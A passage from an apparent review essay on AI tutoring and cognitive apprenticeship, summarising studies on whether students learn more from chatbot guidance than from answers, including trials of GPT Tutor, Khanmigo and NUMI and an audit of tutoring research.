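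This is the closest that model training comes to exploration in Collins and colleagues' sense, since people set the general goal and the model chose its own steps towards it. Bailey and colleagues also taught it how to choose, by reading the problems from a long test run and rewriting the Guide's instructions to address the faults they found. But unlike a student, the model couldn't drop a theorem for a more interesting one it had found.

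The method also needs a way to check answers. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, point out that without one, the problem-writer can't estimate which problems the solver can almost solve, and may alternate between trivial tasks and impossible ones. No program can compute a success rate for an exercise that Collins and colleagues suggest, in which students defend the most outrageous thesis they can devise.

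### Students who watch but don't practise

When the model is the teacher, learners should need it least during exploration. Hak, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Without Doing*, studied whether students reach that stage. They asked 14 students in introductory programming courses to think aloud while writing three programs: one to find the largest of several numbers, one to count down from ten with a one-second delay, and a game of the student's own design. The students could use any resource. The researchers divided the recordings into 552 segments and coded what each student was doing.

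Of the 14 students, nine used a language model for the first task and 12 for each of the others. Eleven asked for a complete solution at least once, and 11 copied code from a response. Eight read the generated code, for nearly four minutes on average, while the seven who adapted code spent less than a minute adapting it. Hak and colleagues call this pattern "pseudo-apprenticeship". The students treated the model's output as an expert's demonstration and seldom went on to practise, explain their choices or work independently.

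The game was the task most like exploration because the students had to decide what to build, but some left even that decision to a model. Four began by asking a model for ideas, and one who asked for "other game options" got a finished game and used most of it.

The problem came partly from the chatbots. One student pasted in the task and wrote "do not give me the answer but teach me how to do it", and still received the complete code. Another asked only for help getting started and got a full solution.

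Hak and colleagues selected students who already used language models for coursework, and they had no comparison group working without one. A one-hour session is also too short to show whether students become more independent over a term. No student asked a model to write code for the first task, which resembled their coursework. The students may therefore have relied on demonstrations mainly when they didn't know enough to start, which is when an apprentice is supposed to watch. The study is good evidence of how these students worked in that hour, but it didn't measure what they learned.

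### Rewarding a user's independence

A developer who wanted users to outgrow the chatbot couldn't simply reward it when they stopped asking for help. Users stop for different reasons, and they also carry on for different reasons:

| | Later succeeds alone | Later fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using the chatbot | Has moved on to harder problems | Depends on the chatbot |
| Stops using the chatbot | No longer needs help | Gave up or went elsewhere |

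Rewarding continued use favours the top row and rewarding declining use favours the bottom row, but only a test of unassisted performance distinguishes the columns. To measure exploration, the test must also let the learner choose the problem. A developer could give her the data on teenagers without a question, then have a judge score whether she asked one the data could answer and whether she answered it. Nobody appears to have trained a model on how independent its real users became.

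Such a reward would conflict with the figures that companies usually watch. Suppose one tutor makes a learner independent after four weeks of three sessions each, and another keeps her coming back at the same rate for forty weeks. The second tutor gets ten times as many sessions. A learner who has mastered one subject may return for another, which reduces the conflict, but extra sessions show up in the figures sooner than independence does.

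User satisfaction may not be a useful guide either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked disempowering them. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses also sometimes chose the more disempowering response. These conversations were a small minority and needn't have involved learning, so they are only indirect evidence about tutoring. The high ratings may also reflect a real wish to let someone else decide, which a developer can't dismiss as a rating error.

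### Users who only want the task done

Many people who ask a chatbot for a countdown timer want only the timer, and a chatbot that insisted on giving them a lesson would be condescending and slow. Nine of Hak and colleagues' students gave efficiency as their main reason for using a language model. One said, "I would absolutely prioritize my grade over my learning". Research on help-seeking distinguishes instrumental requests, for hints that let someone carry on alone, from executive requests, for a complete answer that saves effort. Executive requests are often reasonable, so a reward for independence should apply only when the user wants to learn.

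The model can sometimes tell whether a user wants to learn or just wants an answer. In a school product, a teacher's instruction can make this clear, and so can a user who writes "teach me". Someone who includes a partial attempt and asks why it fails probably wants to understand it. A pasted exercise is as ambiguous as the earlier request to solve an equation. People's descriptions of their own habits are also unreliable. Many of the students Hak and colleagues studied described language models as a last resort, but recordings showed most of them turning to one as soon as their code failed to compile.

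When the evidence is ambiguous, the model can ask whether the user wants the finished code or help writing it. Let q be the probability that the user wants to learn, L the cost of giving such a user the answer, T the cost of tutoring someone who just wants the task done, and c the cost of asking. The expected costs are

answering = qL

tutoring = (1 − q)T

asking = c

If L and T are both 1 and c is 0.1, asking is best when q is 0.3, because its expected loss is 0.1, compared with 0.3 for answering and 0.7 for tutoring. When q is 0.05, the model should answer, because the expected loss of answering falls to 0.05. L is hard to set because the harm of giving a learner the answer shows only later, if at all.

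Much of what went wrong in Hak and colleagues' study could be detected without guessing at motives, because the students who asked to be taught, or for help getting started, had made clear how much help they wanted. A judge model could compare the help requested with the help given, from the transcript alone, and penalize any excess.

The hardest case is a student who wants the assignment finished when her teacher wants her to learn from it. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that people who read for a reward are less likely to read on their own, so pressure from grades may discourage exploration. A school can instruct its own tutor to withhold the solution, but the student can ask another chatbot for it.

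## Whether people learn more from guidance than from answers

A tutor that withholds a solution makes the student work harder, which is worthwhile only if she can do more on her own afterwards. Teachers used the methods of cognitive apprenticeship long before chatbots could, so there is evidence from classrooms as well as recent trials with language models.

### Reciprocal teaching

The most striking results Collins and colleagues report come from reciprocal teaching, in which pupils take turns leading a discussion of a text. The table gives reading comprehension scores for groups of different sizes.

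| Setting | Before | After | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual poor readers (pilot) | 15% | 85% | 60% after six months, then 85% after one more session |
| Pairs | About 20% | About 60% | Very little change after eight weeks |
| Classroom groups of five | About 40% | About 75% | Slight decline after eight weeks |

The gain looks smaller in the classroom groups, but those pupils also started higher. As a share of the possible improvement, the gain was about 82% in the pilot, 50% in pairs and 58% in the classroom groups.

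Collins and colleagues don't compare these scores with those of pupils taught in other ways. In 1994, Barak Rosenshine and Carla Meister reviewed 16 studies that did. On tests written by the experimenters, the median advantage of reciprocal teaching was 0.88 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 81st percentile. On standardized tests it was 0.32, enough to reach about the 63rd. The lower figure probably better reflects how much the method helps pupils read outside the lessons, because experimenters' own tests tend to resemble the exercises used in the lessons.

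The gains don't always last. Dennen describes a 1998 study by Brand-Gruwel and colleagues of pupils who had trouble both decoding words and understanding texts. Reciprocal teaching clearly helped them at first, but on a later test they did not differ significantly from the control group.

Because reciprocal teaching combines several methods, these results can't show which of them helped. Scardamalia and Bereiter came closer to separating the effects of different methods in their work on writing. They gave children separate aids for evaluating a draft, diagnosing its faults and deciding on revisions, and each aid helped independently of the others. When they combined the aids with modeling and had children investigate their own thinking, revisions to ideas became ten times as frequent. But the aids they tested separately were all forms of scaffolding, so the results don't show how scaffolding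 compares with modeling.

### Reviews of cognitive apprenticeship

Dennen reviewed research on the whole framework and found only small pockets of experiments, many of them done in isolation. Much of the other research consists of case studies. She values these for showing what is possible in ordinary classrooms but doesn't think they support general conclusions.

One experiment in the review did test most of the sequence. In 2001, Hendricks taught students to judge whether a research study had found a cause-and-effect relationship. One group had a lecture and a practice activity. The second group had discussion, modeling, coaching and scaffolding that faded as each student improved, and then students reflected aloud on what they had learned. The second group did better on a test at the end, but two weeks later the groups did not differ significantly on a task that required them to apply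 the idea in a very different setting. Only two students completed that task successfully, both from the second group, which is too few to support a conclusion. Hendricks suggests that such transfer may be hard to produce with any kind of teaching.

In another study, by Parker and Hess, student teachers took part in model class discussions and reflected on them to prepare for leading their own. The discussions went well, but the student teachers didn't learn how to lead one. They had been paying attention to the topic, and nobody had pointed out what the leader was doing. Someone who reads a chatbot's demonstration to get an answer could miss the method in the same way.

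The kind of support matters too, and in one study doing part of the task for learners worked better than giving them hints. Chang, Sung and Chen had biology students make concept maps, which are diagrams of how ideas relate. Students who filled in the blank outline of an expert's map learned more than those who drew their own on paper. Students who built their own map on a computer, with hints based on the expert's, did no better than the paper group.

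### The dispute over minimal guidance

In 2006, Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued against teaching beginners by having them discover things with little guidance. They reasoned that working memory can handle only a few new items at once, and that searching for a solution uses up this capacity. A beginner may therefore eventually solve the problem without remembering a method that would solve the next one. Experts can manage with little guidance because they already have many methods in long-term memory. Kirschner and colleagues recommended full explanations and worked examples until learners know enough to guide themselves.

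In an experiment by David Klahr and Milena Nigam, children had to learn to design a fair test by changing only one thing at a time. Of the children given direct instruction, 77% mastered the idea, compared with 23% of those who explored the same equipment alone.

Of the six methods, this objection applies mainly to exploration. It also counts against coaching in which the tutor answers every request from a beginner with another question. It supports modeling, since a worked example is a kind of demonstration, and scaffolding at the start. It is compatible with fading, since Sweller also helped to establish the expertise reversal effect.

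Cindy Hmelo-Silver, Ravit Golan Duncan and Clark Chinn replied in 2007 that problem-based and inquiry courses aren't minimally guided, because good ones contain a lot of scaffolding. Collins and colleagues could defend exploration the same way, since they want students to be prepared for it. Sweller, Kirschner and Clark answered that if scaffolding helps, teachers might as well provide the ultimate scaffold, a complete solution.

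A worked example teaches only if the learner studies the steps and then, usually, tries a similar problem alone. A chatbot that solves the homework seems to provide such an example, but a learner who just copies the last line of the solution doesn't learn from it.

Research on discovery learning partly supports both sides. In a 2011 meta-analysis of 164 studies by Louis Alfieri and colleagues, explicit teaching beat unassisted discovery by 0.38 standard deviations, while guided discovery beat a mixture of other kinds of teaching by 0.30. Dennen's review describes an experiment in which Coltman, Petyaeva and Anghileri gave young children puzzles about three-dimensional shapes. Some children worked alone, and others got help that increased only as needed. Three days later, the children who had received help completed 90.7% of the tasks, and the others completed 33.3%. Of the children offered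 help, 28% needed no more than guided reflection, and the rest succeeded once an adult modeled the task.

These comparisons are mostly between help and no help. A 1995 study of mathematics groups by Webb, Troper and Fall is more relevant to the choice between explaining and answering. Students who got no help, or only the right answer, tended to avoid further work on the problem. Those who got explanations were more likely to rework it, and this kind of activity predicted achievement. The researchers did not assign students to kinds of help, so stronger or keener students may have received more explanations. If the result is right, an explanation is useful mainly because of what the learner does next, which would help explain why receiving explanations often brings little benefit by itself.

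### A chatbot that answers and one that gives hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared answers with hints most directly in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

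The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice sessions. One group had only books and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that behaved much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with more detailed instructions. GPT Tutor asked students to show their work so far, began with as little information as possible, gave more if they were still stuck, and never gave the full solution. If a student got the right answer unaided, it asked for an explanation. These instructions amount to coaching, scaffolding and articulation, but they did not reduce the help from one session to the next.

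The scores below add each estimated effect to the average of the group with books and notes.

| Practice condition | Practice score (%) | Exam score without help (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its users' exam scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of students who had only books and notes. Guidance therefore avoided the harm caused by giving answers, but it produced no exam gain over having no chatbot. The paper was published in a journal in 2025 under a more precise title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

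The two chatbots differed in more than their willingness to answer. GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes supplied by the school's teachers, while GPT Base had neither. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Students who used GPT Base may have done worse because they learned errors from it.

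Bastani and colleagues think copying is the more likely explanation. On problems where GPT Base often made logical errors, students who used it scored lower in practice, but the researchers found no sign that these errors carried over to the matching exam problems, as one would expect if students copied the answers without following the reasoning. Most of the students' messages also just repeated the question or asked for the answer. Some doubt remains, because the estimated harm in the same analysis for problems the chatbot always got right is only 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, which is too imprecise to show that correct answers alone did any harm.

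It is less clear why GPT Tutor's students didn't do better than those with books. The GPT Tutor students sent more messages than GPT Base's students, and their messages became more substantial over the four sessions, so they don't seem to have lost interest. Working through problems with a textbook may already have been good preparation for an exam on similar problems. The exam also came straight after practice, so it couldn't measure any difference in what students remembered later.

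The students misjudged the effect. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, although they hadn't. A developer who trained a tutor on these students' opinions would have had no warning that GPT Base was harming them and would have overestimated GPT Tutor.

### Whether students use the guidance

Students can't learn from a tutor they ignore. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo offered hints and questions instead of answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included some practice software without a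 conversational tutor.

The program raised mathematics scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. Many students left the remedial sessions as they improved but still counted in this average. The estimated effect of a full year of active participation was 0.14. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, focuses on the 0.14 estimate.

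Both figures describe the whole program, including its videos and its exercises matched to each student's level. Oreopoulos and Low point out that earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI imply similar gains per hour of practice, so the scores can be explained without the AI tutor.

The message records from the second year also suggest that Khanmigo contributed little. Although 96% of students tried it at least once, the median student sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days. The median student wrote to Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening the tutor automatically, but this did not detectably change how often students wrote to it.

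This trial therefore provides little evidence about what students would gain from guidance they used. It shows that developers can't assume students will take part in the conversation. Simulated students always reply, so training a tutor on them doesn't prepare it for students who never open the chat window.

### The same software with and without a tutor

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of guidance. More than 6,000 middle-school students in the same district used NUMI, a practice program with short videos, immediate feedback and worked solutions. For a random half of the comparison, the software was the same except that it also had an AI tutor beside each exercise, designed to guide students without giving direct answers.

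The researchers also varied whether students had to reach mastery by answering three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They expected this rule to discourage copying, because a student who got one answer from the tutor would still have to solve the next question. Each student practised one of two sets of topics and took a short test on both about a week later. The set a student hadn't practised served as a baseline.

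Students with the tutor worked more slowly. In the first exercise, they completed about one fewer question and spent about 1.6 minutes longer on each. But after a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right and needed fewer attempts to recover. These effects were larger under the mastery rule.

A week later, the benefit was small. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question from the first exercise they had practised, but the difference was only marginally significant. The tutor made essentially no difference on the corresponding question from the topic they hadn't practised. This is weak evidence that students remembered more, and there was no sign that they could apply it to the other topic.

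Practising the topic at all also had an effect of roughly three points, so there may not have been much learning in a single class period for a tutor to improve. The mastery rule alone led students to attempt 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who met the program's definition of mastery, three correct answers in a row, by 28.7 percentage points, but it produced no clear gain on the later test.

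Oreopoulos told FutureEd's *From the Field* that the result offered "at least some hints" of value compared with having no AI.

The trial is still better evidence for guidance than a comparison with students who had no help would be, because the students without the tutor could look at worked solutions. It therefore tested whether guidance adds anything to those solutions. It didn't compare a tutor that shows its own reasoning with one that gives only the answer.

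### Larger gains against other comparisons

Several trials report larger benefits, but they compare the chatbot with something other than giving students answers. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 study by Greg Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard undergraduates had one physics lesson in a well-designed active class and another with an AI tutor built for the course, in random order. Learning gains were roughly twice as large with the tutor, on a test given immediately afterwards. This is impressive given the quality of the class, but such a tutor also differs from a class in pace and individual attention, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gain came from guiding students instead of giving them answers.

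Oreopoulos and Low also cite a trial by Henkel and colleagues in eleven Ghanaian schools. Students who had two sessions a week with a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp gained about 0.36 standard deviations more than the comparison students. Oreopoulos and colleagues describe the tutoring as supplementary, so the extra practice may explain part of the gain.

Written help can be useful without a conversation. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive help from ChatGPT, help from human tutors or no help with algebra and statistics problems. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help. The ChatGPT and tutor groups didn't differ significantly, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of help were equivalent.

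Engaging learners in conversation doesn't guarantee that they learn more, either. Adak and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Robin Schmucker and colleagues tested Ruffle&Riley, a system where two AI agents follow a lesson script that teachers can edit. Learners who used it were more engaged than those who simply read, but had no significant short-term advantage in learning.

A randomized trial described by Oreopoulos and colleagues offers some evidence that guidance helps students learn. In the trial, an AI program suggested replies to human tutors. The assisted tutors' students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, with larger gains for students of weaker tutors. The assisted tutors also asked more guiding questions and were less likely to give away answers. This fits the case for guidance, but the suggestions may have improved other parts of the tutoring too.

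None of these trials varied only whether learners saw the reasoning behind an answer. The online experiment in *Turning Errors into Successes* came closest, and in it, explaining the correct answer produced no reliable gain over giving the answer alone. An explanation isn't necessarily modeling, so this result doesn't establish whether modeling works. But it is a reason not to assume that people learn more merely because a chatbot shows its reasoning.

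### What tutoring studies measure

Trials with human learners make up a small part of this research. In their October 2026 audit, Adak and colleagues classified 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each could support.

| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| A component of the system or a single response | 12 |
| Quality of the teaching | 49 |
| Behaviour or performance on a later task | 17 |
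| Learning gains in people | 9 |
| Transfer or delayed retention in people | 1 |

Ten studies measured human learning, but only the NUMI experiment, which found a marginal gain a week later, reached the top level. The levels describe what a study measured, not how well its researchers carried it out or whether the tutor worked. The Khanmigo trial is one level lower, although it lasted two years, and so is the Ruffle&Riley study, which found no significant advantage.

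Adak and colleagues warn against reading the other 78 studies as failures, because many of them concern simulated students or methods of evaluation and never claimed to show that people learned. Their collection is also incomplete, omitting the Turkish trial, for example. But of the 34 studies that measured some later outcome, only ten measured human learning.

The gap is widest for trained tutors. According to the audit's coding, 15 of the 88 studies trained a tutor or its teaching policy, and only one of these measured human learning. In that study, Chung and colleagues' programming course, the training applied to the choice of practice problems, not the chatbot's replies. The other 14 relied on raters, judge models, simulated students or similar measures.

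Google's trial in five British secondary schools, which isn't in the audit, did use a model trained for teaching. Oreopoulos and Low report that students did at least as well when the model drafted the messages as when a human tutor worked alone. But a human tutor checked every message before sending it, and the trial didn't compare the model with a version not trained for teaching.
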